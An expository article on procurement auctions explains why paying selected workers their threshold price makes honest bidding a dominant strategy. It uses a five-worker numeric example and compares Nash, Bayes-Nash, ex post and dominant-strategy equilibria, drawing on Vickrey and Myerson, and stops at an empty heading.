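# Threshold Payments and Honest Bidding in Procurement Auctions with Private Reservation Prices

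## What does the buyer not know, and what does each worker decide?

In a procurement auction, or reverse auction, the bidders sell and the person running the auction buys. Several workers each name a price at which they would do a job, and the buyer uses those prices to decide whom to select and what to pay. Governments award contracts and manufacturers buy parts this way. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) describes blockchain networks that have to buy computing work from strangers.

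The natural payment for a selected worker is the price that worker named. Another option is the threshold payment, which is the highest price the worker could have named and still got the job. The literature on it goes back to the economist William Vickrey's work in 1961. The threshold payment seems oddly generous, but it can remove a worker's motive for naming a false price. Whether it does depends on what each party knows and what the workers want.

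### The rules

Beil (2010), in *Procurement Auctions*, defines an auction format as the rules for submitting bids and for using them to determine the winner and the payments. In an open-descending auction, the kind most people in industry think of, the buyer keeps lowering the price and suppliers drop out until one remains. In a sealed-bid auction, which the US government normally uses to award contracts, each supplier submits a price without seeing the others' prices. Threshold payments are easiest to follow with sealed bids, because each worker acts once and cannot react to the others.

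A *bid* is the price a worker tells the buyer. Before any bids come in, the buyer commits to two rules. For every possible list of bids, the *selection rule* determines which workers get the job, and the *payment rule* determines how much each worker receives. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) defines both rules this way and requires that workers who are not selected receive nothing.

Overbooked flights are an everyday example. The blog Conversable Economist (2017) reprints a 1968 proposal by the economist Julian Simon, in which an airline agent hands every ticket-holder an envelope and a form and asks for the lowest sum they would accept to wait for the next flight. The passengers are the workers, waiting is the job, and the obvious way to choose passengers is to take the lowest sums. The airline still has to decide whether to pay the sum on the form or some other amount, and that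 choice affects what passengers write down.

Some markets let workers name prices but have no selection rule in this sense. *Liftago On-Demand Transport Dataset and Market Formation Algorithm Based on Machine Learning* (2016) describes a Prague taxi app where drivers who accept a request each offer a price and the passenger picks one offer. A passenger may prefer a nearer car to a cheaper one, so the bids alone don't determine who gets the ride, and there is no threshold to pay.

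### What the buyer does not know

The buyer does not know each worker's *reservation price*, the lowest payment at which the worker would rather do the job than not. This is usually called the worker's "cost" in the literature. For example, *Repeated Descent* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias, 2026) defines an agent's private cost as the minimum payment at which the agent is willing to provide the service.

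"Cost" here includes effort, any spending on travel, materials or child care, and the value of whatever the worker would otherwise have done with the time, such as another paid job or gardening. Mas and Pallais (2019), in *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time*, estimated some of these costs. They advertised real phone-survey and data-entry jobs, and asked each applicant to choose between two versions of a job that differed by five hours a week and in the hourly wage. By varying the wages at random, they estimated how much extra pay applicants needed to accept the extra five hours. For unemployed applicants, the leisure and housework lost to a full-time job were worth 60 percent of the worker's after-tax marginal product (the value of what the worker adds, less tax). Including fixed costs of employment and child care raised the figure to 72 percent. Applicants also wanted more pay for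 each additional hour as their hours increased. They were mostly women looking for temporary work from home, though Mas and Pallais found similar values when they reweighted the sample to resemble US hourly workers.

An average reservation wage doesn't help a buyer much with the particular workers who turn up. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, studied workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and estimated a median reservation wage of $1.38 an hour. The distribution was roughly log-normal, so most workers had fairly low reservation wages and a few had much higher ones. A person's reservation wage also changes over time. Chen, Ding and colleagues, in *Reservation Wages and Workers’ Valuation of Job Flexibility*, used a large field experiment at Uber to measure this variation, along with the differences between drivers.

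A buyer wants to hire three of five workers, A, B, C, D and E, whose reservation prices are 10, 14, 16, 18 and 40 dollars. If the buyer knew these prices, it could hire A, B and C for about 40 dollars in total by offering each a few cents more than their reservation price. McAfee and McMillan (1989) similarly point out in *Government procurement and international trade* that a government that knew every firm's costs could order from the cheapest supplier without a sealed tender. Beil adds that a buyer with full knowledge may still hold an auction to convince suppliers that the price is fair.

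The buyer could also announce a *posted price*, fixed before any bids come in, and see who accepts. A posted price of 17 dollars would attract exactly A, B and C. At 15 dollars C would stay away, and at 20 dollars four people would want three jobs. But to know that 17 dollars would work, the buyer would already need a rough idea of the lowest prices C and D would accept.

Models differ in how much the buyer knows about costs. In McAfee and McMillan's model, the government cannot see any firm's cost but knows the probability distribution the costs are drawn from. In *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers* (2025), the buyer has no information about costs. Threshold payments work under either assumption, since the buyer computes them from the bids.

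### Why the buyer cannot simply ask

Suppose the buyer asks all five workers for their reservation prices and promises to pay the three lowest exactly what they say. If A truthfully says 10 dollars, the payment only matches A's reservation price, so A gains nothing. If A says 15, the buyer still selects A, and A gains 5 dollars. Every worker therefore has a reason to ask for more. The buyer then overpays, and may also choose the wrong workers. If A says 20 while the others tell the truth, the buyer selects D instead, and a worker who needs 18 dollars does a job that A would have done for 10.

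Ferraro (2008), in *Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services*, describes the problem in conservation, where agencies pay landowners to look after land. The landowners know better than the agencies what compliance costs them, and they use this knowledge to get higher payments. Economists call the excess an *informational rent*, which is the part of a payment that a worker collects because only the worker knows the true cost.

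In *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, Singer and Mittal (2013) had Mechanical Turk workers bid to estimate the share of red in pie charts. Each worker could bid up to 15 times and was paid their own bid whenever it was accepted, but wasn't told how acceptance worked. In one group, Singer and Mittal accepted every bid until a worker had earned 3 dollars, and bids rose as the acceptances came in. In another group, they rejected every bid, and bids fell. They read this as clear evidence that workers will state false costs when they expect to profit.

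The evidence is limited. By the fourth round, only 16 bidders remained in the first group and 10 in the second, and the average bid can rise because low bidders have left. A worker who has done several rounds of pie charts may also want more money for the next one. But tiredness cannot explain why people who had done no charts lowered their bids, and on balance the strategic explanation seems better.

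### What a worker decides, and what the worker wants

Each worker decides one thing, the bid. Write *c* for a worker's reservation price, *b* for the bid and *p* for the payment. *Honest bidding* means setting *b* equal to *c*. Charalampopoulos and colleagues, like most of the literature, then measure how well the worker does with a formula in two cases:

- gain = *p* − *c*, if the buyer selects the worker
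- gain = 0, if the buyer does not

The bid does not appear in the formula because it affects a worker's gain only through selection and the payment. A worker with a reservation price of 16 who gets the job and receives 18 gains 2 dollars, whether the bid was 12 or 16. If the same worker gets the job and receives 13, the worker loses 3 dollars and would have done better to stay at home. A worker who is not selected gains zero because the reservation price already includes the value of whatever the worker would otherwise do with the time.

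Four assumptions stand behind the formula, and the argument for honest bidding weakens when one of them fails.

The first assumption is that each worker knows their own *c*. This is nearly true for an hour of data entry, but less true for a plumber quoting for a leak that nobody has found yet.

The second assumption is that *c* does not depend on what the other workers know. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) discusses the corresponding assumption for auctions in which bidders buy, where each bidder's value for the object takes the place of *c*. They argue that it fits best when bidders will simply consume the good, since enjoyment is personal. It fits badly for mineral rights, because the ore is worth about the same to everybody, and each bidder has only an estimate of that value and would revise it after seeing a rival's. Similarly, if one plumber has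 already opened up the wall, what that plumber found could change the others' estimates of their own costs.

The third assumption is that workers care only about money, meaning that a worker prefers one outcome to another exactly when it brings that worker a larger gain. Envy of a better-paid colleague and loyalty to the buyer play no part. Real workers are not quite like this. Some of Horton and Chilton's subjects seemed to work towards a target, and preferred total earnings that divide evenly by five, which the formula doesn't account for.

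The last is that each worker does one unit of work, so the buyer only decides whether to hire each worker. Singer and Mittal's workers stated both a price per task and how many tasks they wanted, so they could misreport two things instead of one.

### The honest outcome

Suppose all five workers bid honestly and the buyer's selection rule is to take the three lowest bids. The bids are 10, 14, 16, 18 and 40, so the buyer selects A, B and C.

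A worker's *threshold* is the bid below which the buyer selects that worker and above which the buyer does not, with everybody else's bids held fixed. The other four workers bid 14, 16, 18 and 40. A gets one of the three jobs by bidding lower than the third-lowest of these, which is D's 18, so A's threshold is 18. If A bids exactly 18, the buyer needs some way to break the tie. B and C also have thresholds of 18.

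| Worker | Reservation price and bid | Threshold | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| B | 14 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| C | 16 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| D | 18 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 40 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

D and E also have thresholds. To get a job, either would have to bid under 16, which would push out C.

The buyer pays A, B and C their common threshold of 18 dollars, a price that none of them can change with their own bid while still getting the job. All three receive the same amount because the jobs are identical and the buyer selects on price alone. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) applies the same rule to personal data, with the buyer taking a fixed number of the lowest bidders and paying each of them the next-lowest bid. With a single job, the payment is the second-lowest bid. Beil's open-descending auction also ends at that price, because the last rival drops out there.

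The work costs the three workers 40 dollars in total, 10 for A, 14 for B and 16 for C, and no other three of the five could do it for less. The buyer pays 54 dollars. The extra 14 dollars is the sum of the workers' gains of 8, 4 and 2, and it is an informational rent of the kind Ferraro describes. McAfee and McMillan treat such rents as something the buyer has to offer to get bidders to reveal what they know. That is a fair way to see the 14 dollars, though it doesn't settle whether another payment rule would get the same work for less.

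### The buyer's cap

Many buyers also set a limit above which they will not buy. This is usually called a "reserve price", but *buyer's cap* is clearer because "reserve price" is easily confused with "reservation price". The buyer chooses the cap and can apply the same one to everyone, whereas each worker has their own reservation price, which nobody else knows. In McAfee and McMillan's account, the buyer rejects every bid when even the best supplier would cost more than the goods are worth. Singer and Mittal allowed no bid above 40 cents in one of their experiments.

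If the buyer announces that no bid over 17 dollars will be accepted, A, B and C each lose the job by bidding above 17, so their thresholds drop from 18 to 17 and the total payment falls to 51 dollars. With a cap of 15, the buyer loses C, pays A and B 15 dollars each, and has one job unfilled. Having no cap can be worse. Garimidi and colleagues point out that the buyer in their own auction could end up owing an arbitrarily large sum, and they suggest a maximum bid as one remedy. In the five-worker example, if D fell ill, the thresholds of A, B and C would rise to E's bid of 40 and the total payment to 120 dollars. If E also dropped out, the buyer would have only three workers for three jobs and would have to select them all at any price, so they would have no threshold without a cap.

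## What does it mean for honest bidding to be an equilibrium?

The 18-dollar payments to A, B and C assume that all five workers bid honestly, but the rules don't force them to. The usual defence of this assumption is that honest bidding is an *equilibrium*. Roughly, this means that no worker can gain by a *deviation*, a change in their own bid while everyone else bids as before. Economists have several precise versions of this idea, which differ mostly in how much a worker has to know about the other four.

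All the versions compare workers' gains. Worker *i*, who has reservation price *c*ᵢ, gains *g*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ; *c*ᵢ) by bidding *b*ᵢ when the other workers submit the list of bids *b*₋ᵢ.

### Nash equilibrium

A list of bids is a *Nash equilibrium* if every worker's bid is a *best response* to the bids the others actually make, so that no other bid would earn the worker more. For every worker *i* and every alternative bid *b*′:

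*g*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ; *c*ᵢ) ≥ *g*ᵢ(*b*′, *b*₋ᵢ; *c*ᵢ)

Suppose the buyer uses *pay-as-bid*, where each selected worker receives their own bid. Bids are in whole dollars and the buyer settles ties at random. One Nash equilibrium has A, B and C bidding 17, D bidding 18 and E bidding 40. A gains 7 dollars. If A bid 18 instead, A would tie with D for the last job and have an even chance of gaining 8 dollars, for an expected gain of only 4. The same change would lower B's expected gain from 3 dollars to 2 and leave C's at 1, so neither benefits from raising their bid. D could get a job only by accepting 17 dollars or less for work that costs D 18. Honest bidding is not a Nash equilibrium under pay-as-bid, because A gains by asking for more than 10.

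A can settle on 17 only by knowing roughly what D will bid. Garimidi and colleagues assume such knowledge when they study auctions that do not reward honesty. They treat every supplier's cost as *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They defend the assumption for repeated auctions with public bids, where participants may learn each other's costs over time. That is reasonable for a blockchain, but not for five strangers who each submit one sealed bid.

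### Types and beliefs

If C doesn't know D's reservation price and D doesn't know C's, each has to guess what the other will bid, and also what the other is guessing. In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi showed how to model this. He combined everything a player knows privately into the player's *type*, and treated the types as drawn at random before the game starts. Each player sees their own type and assigns probabilities to everybody else's. This turns the problem into an ordinary game with a chance move at the beginning.

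In the simplest auction models, a worker's type is just their reservation price. *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026) uses such a model for pay-as-bid procurement. Each supplier sees only their own cost, everyone knows the distributions that the costs come from, and a strategy is a rule that turns a cost into a bid. E's strategy has to include a bid for a reservation price of 12, even though E's is actually 40, because the other workers don't know E's reservation price and their best bids depend on what E would bid at each possible one.

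Write *s*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ) for the bid that worker *i*'s strategy gives at reservation price *c*ᵢ. A list of strategies is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if, for every worker *i*, every reservation price *c*ᵢ and every alternative bid *b*′:

average of *g*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*c*₋ᵢ); *c*ᵢ) ≥ average of *g*ᵢ(*b*′, *s*₋ᵢ(*c*₋ᵢ); *c*ᵢ)

The average runs over the other workers' reservation prices *c*₋ᵢ, weighted by worker *i*'s beliefs about them. With a single pay-as-bid job, the average is (*b* − *c*) times the probability that a bid of *b* wins.

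Under pay-as-bid, A's best bid can change with the probabilities A assigns to what it must bid to get a job, even if A's reservation price stays at 10. Suppose A thinks it is equally likely to need a bid below 18 or a bid below 12. A bid of 17 gains 7 dollars half the time, or 3.50 on average, and a bid of 11 gains a certain 1 dollar, so A bids 17. If A thinks the chance of 18 is only one in ten, a bid of 17 gains 70 cents on average, so A bids 11.

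A worker's beliefs need not follow from its reservation price either. C may have heard that D has just lost a big contract and is desperate for work. Another worker who also has a reservation price of 16 but hasn't heard this is a different type. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, explain that assuming less common knowledge amounts to allowing more types. They start from the economist Robert Wilson's complaint that game theorists assume too much common knowledge, including knowledge of one player's probability estimates about another. They also describe a model by Fang and Morris in which each bidder receives a noisy signal of the rival's value. In that model, the standard result that first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same revenue on average no longer holds.

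### Copying a bid that nobody can see

The Bayes-Nash definition covers every possible deviation, and for honest bidding there is a neat way to describe them all. Since the bids are sealed, A can't read C's bid and imitate it. But A can submit 16, the bid that A would have made with a reservation price of 16. If honest bidding is the strategy under test, every bid is the honest bid of some reservation price. So a worker who deviates is always copying another reservation price, and the condition to check, for every pair *c* and *c*′, is:

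average gain of a worker with reservation price *c* who bids *c* ≥ average gain of the same worker who bids *c*′

Economists call these conditions *incentive constraints*. They give "copying another worker's bid" a precise meaning when nobody can see anyone else's bid. A copies the bid that a worker with some possible reservation price would make, whether or not such a worker has turned up.

The same trick works when the equilibrium isn't honest. If workers follow a strategy *s*, a worker with reservation price *c* can imitate one with reservation price *c*′ by bidding *s*(*c*′). There may also be bids that *s* doesn't assign to any reservation price, and we have to check separately that no worker gains by making them. This is often easy, as under pay-as-bid, where a worker who bids below the lowest bid anyone makes wins no more often than with that lowest bid and is paid less for winning.

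### Ex post equilibrium and dominant strategies

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium can leave people with regrets. In the example above, A bids 17 because it is the better bet, and half the time it turns out that 11 would have won. In an *ex post equilibrium* this can't happen. No worker would want to change their bid even after learning everyone's reservation price, provided the others have followed their strategies. The inequality is the Bayes-Nash one without the averaging, and it has to hold for every *c*ᵢ, every *b*′ and every list *c*₋ᵢ:

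*g*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*c*₋ᵢ); *c*ᵢ) ≥ *g*ᵢ(*b*′, *s*₋ᵢ(*c*₋ᵢ); *c*ᵢ)

A *dominant strategy* is a best response whatever the others bid, sensible or not. Here the others' strategies drop out, and the inequality has to hold for every possible list of bids *b*₋ᵢ:

*g*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ), *b*₋ᵢ; *c*ᵢ) ≥ *g*ᵢ(*b*′, *b*₋ᵢ; *c*ᵢ)

For honest bidding, *s*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ) is simply *c*ᵢ, and the four concepts compare as follows.

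| Concept | Honest bidding has to be a best response to | What a worker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | the others' honest bids at their actual reservation prices | what those bids are |
| Bayes-Nash equilibrium | the others' honest bids, on average | how likely each list of reservation prices is, and that the others bid honestly |
| Ex post equilibrium | the others' honest bids at every list of reservation prices | that the others bid honestly |
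| Dominant strategy | every list of bids | nothing about the others |

If honest bidding is a dominant strategy, it is best against every list of rival bids, including every list of honest ones, so it is also an ex post equilibrium. In an ex post equilibrium, each bidder's honest bid is best for every list of reservation prices when the others bid honestly. It is therefore best on average under any beliefs about those prices, which makes honest bidding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. It is also best for the actual list of prices, so honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium when everyone knows everyone's reservation price.

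None of these implications holds in reverse. A's bet on 17 shows that a bid can be best on average and still be wrong afterwards. Honest bidding can also be an ex post equilibrium without being a dominant strategy when bidders' valuations depend on each other's information. Ciupan (2018), in *Efficient Auctions With Common Values*, gives an example with two art collectors. The first values a painting at their own estimate plus half of the other's, and the second at their own estimate plus a third of the first's. Ciupan describes an auction by Dasgupta and Maskin in which honest bidding is an equilibrium at every pair of estimates. Each collector's bid takes account of what the rival's bid implies about the painting.

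Suppose the first collector's estimate is 9 and the second collector's is 0, but the second collector bids as if it were 8. If the first collector bids honestly, the auction treats the painting as worth 13 to the first collector and 11 to the second. The first collector wins and pays 10 for a painting worth 9. The first collector would have done better by not bidding, so honest bidding is not a dominant strategy. If the second collector had bid honestly with an estimate of 8, the painting would have been worth 13 to the first collector, who would have gained by buying it.

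### Why the gap closes for private costs

The five workers differ from the collectors because D's information has no bearing on what the job costs A. As a result, ex post equilibrium and dominance coincide under fairly mild conditions. Suppose honest bidding is an ex post equilibrium for every possible list of reservation prices, and the other four workers submit any bids, honest or not, say 14, 16, 18 and 40. If their reservation prices were 14, 16, 18 and 40, these bids would be honest, so A's honest bid would be a best response. A's gain depends on the others' bids and A's own reservation price, but not on the others' true reservation prices, so A's honest bid is a best response even if the four bids are dishonest. The same argument applies to every other list of bids, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

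The argument requires that every allowed bid be a possible reservation price and that workers bid directly, without first seeing each other's bids. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) shows why the second condition matters, using a second-price auction in which bidders bid publicly, one after another. The same problem can arise with the five workers and threshold payments. Suppose A bids first, and the other four bid 11 if A bids 10 and 100 otherwise. If A honestly bids 10, A receives 11 and gains 1 dollar. If A bids 9, A receives 100 and gains 90. Honest bidding is still an ex post equilibrium, since workers who bid honestly ignore A's bid. But it is no longer dominant, because the others' strategies can react to A's bid, which sealed bids would prevent.

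### Rules that have to work for all beliefs

A buyer may hope to settle for honest bidding as a Bayes-Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant strategy. Honesty then has to be the best choice only on average, which leaves more payment rules to choose from. Ledyard (1978), in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, starts from several discouraging results, including the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which any non-dictatorial rule for group choice gives people reasons to misreport what they want. Perhaps people who know little about each other are less able to manipulate such rules.

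Ledyard showed that if honest bidding is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium whatever the participants believe, it is also a dominant strategy. The proof is short when costs are private. Bidder A might be certain that the others' reservation prices are 14, 16, 18 and 40. A's expected payoff then depends only on that case, so honest bidding has to be best in that case. A could be equally certain of any other list of prices, so honest bidding has to be best against all of them.

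The 2005 article *Robust mechanism design*, also by Bergemann and Morris, goes further and allows for all the types that Harsanyi's approach permits, with any beliefs about other people's beliefs. It examines when a goal that a designer can reach in Bayes-Nash equilibrium on every such set of types can also be reached in ex post equilibrium. The two are equivalent if participants care about money in the simple way assumed here and payments are unrestricted. The equivalence can fail when payments have to balance, for instance if the workers had to fund one another's payments out of a fixed pot. With private values, ex post and dominant-strategy implementation are the same, so a buyer who can pay each worker any amount loses nothing in the choice of whom to select by insisting on dominant strategies, as long as the rule has to work for all beliefs. A buyer who knows the workers' beliefs may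 be able to do better.

Some researchers drop beliefs and look at the worst case. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, designed a platform where companies running language models bid to answer a user's queries, and a version of the second-price rule sets the payment. The companies don't know their rivals' costs or how many queries will come, and they learn their own costs only by serving queries. A company maximises its worst-case estimated profit by bidding its current estimate of its cost, since any query might be the last. If the companies know the number of queries, the same bidding is only an approximate Nash equilibrium, though the most a company could gain per query by deviating shrinks towards zero. The simple argument for dominance fails here because the auction is repeated, so a bid today also affects what the bidder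 learns and how the platform treats it later.

### The other equilibria of the threshold auction

Honest bidding under threshold payments meets the strictest of the four definitions, because a worker's bid affects whether they get the job but not how much they are paid for it. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states the theorem for auctions that sell an item, where bidding one's true value is *weakly* dominant for a "selfish and greedy" player. "Weakly" means that other bids never do better but may do just as well, so other equilibria can exist.

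Suppose B, C and E bid 0, and A and D bid 100. The buyer selects B, C and E. Each has a threshold of 100 and receives 100 dollars, and no other bid could bring them more. A would have to bid below 0 to get a job, and would then receive nothing for work that costs 10, so A has no reason to change, and neither does D. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though E, the most expensive worker, has a job and A, the cheapest, does not. The table compares it with the honest outcome and another equilibrium of the same kind.

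| | All bid honestly | B, C, E bid 0; A, D bid 100 | A, B, C bid 0; D, E bid 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of A | 8 | 0 | 90 |
| Gain of B | 4 | 86 | 86 |
| Gain of C | 2 | 84 | 84 |
| Gain of D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain of E | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Buyer pays | 54 | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of the work | 40 | 70 | 40 |

*Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives the simplest version for selling auctions, in which one bidder bids as much as the item could be worth to anyone and everyone else bids zero. In *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006) found all the equilibria for three or more buyers bidding on identical items. Their results carry over to procurement if we subtract each worker's reservation price from the buyer's cap, as Palazzotto and Cristi do for pay-as-bid auctions. With a cap of 100, a worker with a reservation price of 10 is in the same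 position as a buyer with a value of 90.

Blume and colleagues found two families of equilibria. In one, there are as many bids at or above the highest possible value as there are items, and the rest are zero, which is the mirror image of the two strange columns in the table. The other, translated to a single job with a cap of 100, might work as follows. Everyone with a reservation price below 20 bids honestly. Above 20, one particular worker always bids 20 and everyone else bids 100. If that worker's reservation price is 60, bidding 20 is safe because it wins only when all the others have bid 100, and then the payment is 100. For the others, with reservation prices above 20, the job never pays enough to be worth taking.

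An equilibrium can have this problem even if it is ex post. Blume and colleagues point out that every equilibrium on their list is ex post, so no bidder has regrets even after all the private information comes out. The earlier argument that ex post implies dominant doesn't apply here, because it depends on the others bidding honestly, so that their bids can take any value. When A and D bid 100 at every reservation price, most lists of bids never occur.

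### For and against ignoring them

All these equilibria rely on *dominated* bids. A bid is dominated if some other bid never does worse and sometimes does better. By bidding 100, A misses the job whenever A's threshold lies between 10 and 100, where an honest bid would have won it at a profit. By bidding 0, E risks getting the job for less than 40 dollars. A and E lose nothing by these bids only if everyone else bids exactly as the equilibrium specifies. If B did not bid, A and D would tie at 100 for the third job, and either could win it for certain by bidding 99 and still be paid 100.

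Ruling out dominated bids leaves honest bidding as the only equilibrium of the threshold auction, but it rules out far fewer equilibria under pay-as-bid. Palazzotto and Cristi construct pay-as-bid equilibria in which suppliers' bids grow without limit and each supplier is almost equally likely to win, whatever their cost. None of these bids is dominated, since a higher bid always earns more if it wins. More generally, Ledyard (1986) shows in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* that almost any behaviour that avoids dominated strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for some way of weighing large gains against small ones. So an observer who doesn't know the suppliers' attitudes to risk can rule out dominated bids and little else, which is enough to predict honest bidding under threshold payments.

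The buyer can also eliminate the other equilibria with a cap. Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, show that with one item and at least three bidders, any effective reserve price leaves a single equilibrium. In procurement, an effective reserve price is a cap below the highest reservation price a worker might have. Suppose reservation prices go up to 100 and the cap is 60. A worker who bids 0 at every reservation price would lose money by winning when it is 80, so a worker with that reservation price stays out. Every worker with a reservation price below 60 then has some chance of facing no competition, and so wants to bid. Their bids can set the payment for other workers, which pushes those workers towards honest bidding too. Blume and colleagues extend the result to several items, but their bidders may want more than one item each, while each of the five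 workers here does one job.

The cap works only because the workers do not know each other's reservation prices. If everybody knew that the prices were 10, 14, 16, 18 and 40, a cap of 30 would still allow an equilibrium in which B, C and D bid 0 and A bids 30.

One reason not to ignore the other equilibria is that the workers may prefer them. Repullo (1985) constructed a two-player example in which each player gets 2 in the dominant-strategy equilibrium and 4 in another Nash equilibrium. The last column of the table has the same feature. Compared with honest bidding, A, B and C each gain more than 80 dollars, D and E are no worse off, and the buyer pays 300 dollars instead of 54. This doesn't seem a serious worry among strangers who bid once, because D and E get nothing for their dominated bids and would have to trust people they have never met. But workers who bid against each other every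 month could take turns, so the argument that they won't make dominated bids is much weaker.

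## Why does paying the threshold make honest bidding a best response?

The proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy under threshold payments considers one worker at a time, with reservation price *c*, and holds the other four bids fixed at any values. The buyer calculates the worker's threshold *t* from those four bids alone, so the worker's own bid can't change it. If the worker bids below *t*, they get a job and receive *t*, and if they bid above *t*, they get no job and no money.

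Leaving ties aside for now, a bid can therefore lead to only two results, a gain of *t* − *c* if it wins or 0 if it loses. The worker is better off winning if *t* is above *c* and losing if *t* is below *c*. An honest bid of *c* wins exactly when *c* is below *t*, so it always leads to the better result.

### The cases one by one

Suppose first that *c* is below *t*. By bidding honestly, the worker wins a job and gains *t* − *c*, which is positive. Any other bid below *t* gives the worker the same job and the same payment *t*, so the gain doesn't change. If the worker bids above *t*, they lose the job and gain nothing.

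Now suppose that *c* is above *t*. The worker gains 0 from any bid above *t*, including the honest one, because it doesn't get the job. If it bids below *t*, it gets the job but is paid *t*, which is less than its cost, and loses *c* − *t*.

In each row of this table, one of the five workers bids dishonestly while the other four bid their reservation prices.

| Worker and bid | Reservation price | Threshold | Gain from honest bid | Gain from this bid |
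|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bids 17 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| C bids 19 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| D bids 15 | 18 | 16 | 0 | −2 |
| E bids 20 | 40 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

A's bid of 17 does no harm, but only because D bid 18. If D had bid 15, A's threshold would have been 16, and A would have lost the job and a gain of 6 dollars by bidding 17. Every dishonest bid carries a similar risk. If the threshold falls between *c* and the bid, a bidder who bid above *c* loses a profitable job, and one who bid below *c* wins an unprofitable job.

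C might bid 19 to try to push up the price. The price does rise, but the buyer now hires A, B and D and pays each of them C's bid of 19, while C gets nothing.

D has the strongest temptation to bid dishonestly, but would lose 2 dollars by bidding 15 to undercut C. A, B and C each receive 18 dollars only because D bid 18. If D bids 15, the lowest rejected bid becomes C's 16, so D receives 16 dollars for work that costs 18.

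A bid is like an instruction to an agent who acts for the worker. By bidding 16, C tells the agent to accept any price above 16 and refuse any price below it. If C bids 19 instead, the agent will refuse 18, which C would have liked to accept. C gains nothing by misleading the agent, because the agent doesn't set the price.

### Ties

An honest bid ties when *c* equals *t*, and the worker then gains 0 with or without the job. A worker with any other reservation price can tie by bidding exactly *t*, but the gain is either *t* − *c* or 0, and an honest bid already gets the larger of the two. For example, suppose C bids 18 and ties with D for the last job. C gains 2 dollars if the buyer picks C and nothing otherwise, while an honest bid of 16 gains 2 dollars for certain.

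The buyer can settle ties by a coin toss, since honest bidding is then best whichever way the coin lands. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls this incentive compatible "in the universal sense", and distinguishes it from honesty that is best only on average over the coin tosses. The difference matters for workers who dislike risk. The safest practice is to fix the tie-breaking rule in advance and make it independent of the bids, as Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026) do in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, so nobody can use their bid to get a better position in a tie.

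### From Vickrey's second price to Myerson's lowest winning bid

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, began by imagining a state agency that buys a commodity from all its sellers and resells it to all its users. If the agency knew the competitive price and could fix it so firmly that no trader expected to influence it, traders would behave competitively. But the agency must get much of the information it needs from the traders, who would shade their reports to try to move the price.

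Vickrey's first proposal was to pay a seller, for each unit, the price that would have resulted if that seller had supplied no further units. This makes honest reports best for each seller, but Vickrey thought it far too expensive, because the agency pays sellers more than it collects from users.

The outlook was better for a single contract or object. In an open auction the price stops near the second-highest value. To get the same result with sealed bids, Vickrey proposed giving the object to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. The argument above applies with the signs reversed. Bidding less than the object is worth can only lose a profitable purchase, and bidding more can only win an unprofitable one. For several identical items, with each bidder wanting at most one, Vickrey set the price at the first rejected bid because a winning bidder could influence the last accepted one.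 With five workers and three jobs, the first rejected bid is D's 18.

Vickrey also pointed out that threshold payments spare bidders from studying the whole market, as they must under pay-as-bid. They need only work out what the object is worth to them, which saves "mental strain" and perhaps money. A doesn't have to weigh the chances of needing a bid below 18 or below 12. A bids 10 and gains 8 dollars in the first case and 2 in the second.

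Vickrey's payments are particular bids, such as the second-highest or the first rejected, and they suit a buyer or seller who ranks the bids and takes the best. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, needed a more general payment rule for a seller who has one object, knows only the probability distributions of the bidders' values, and wants as much revenue as possible. The best auction for this seller gives each bidder a priority level based on their reported value and the distribution it came from. The object goes to the bidder with the highest priority, if that priority exceeds the object's value to the seller. The winner pays the lowest value they could have reported and still won, which is the threshold payment for a selling auction.

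Suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum *m*. A bidder's priority is then twice the reported value minus *m*. If one bidder has a maximum of 100 and reports 70, and another has a maximum of 60 and reports 55, their priorities are 40 and 50, so the second bidder wins despite reporting a lower value. The second bidder could have gone down to 50 before losing, and so pays 50. A second-price rule would not give this price, since the only other bid was 70. The second bidder still has no reason to lie, because the price of 50 comes from the other bidder's report.

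When bidders' values all come from the same distribution, Myerson's auction is usually Vickrey's auction with an added bid from the seller. If every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, that bid is 50.

Myerson required only that honest bidding be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but the payments give a stronger result. He pointed out that the probability distributions don't appear in the payment formula, so bidders want to be honest even if the seller has the distributions wrong.

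### The theorem

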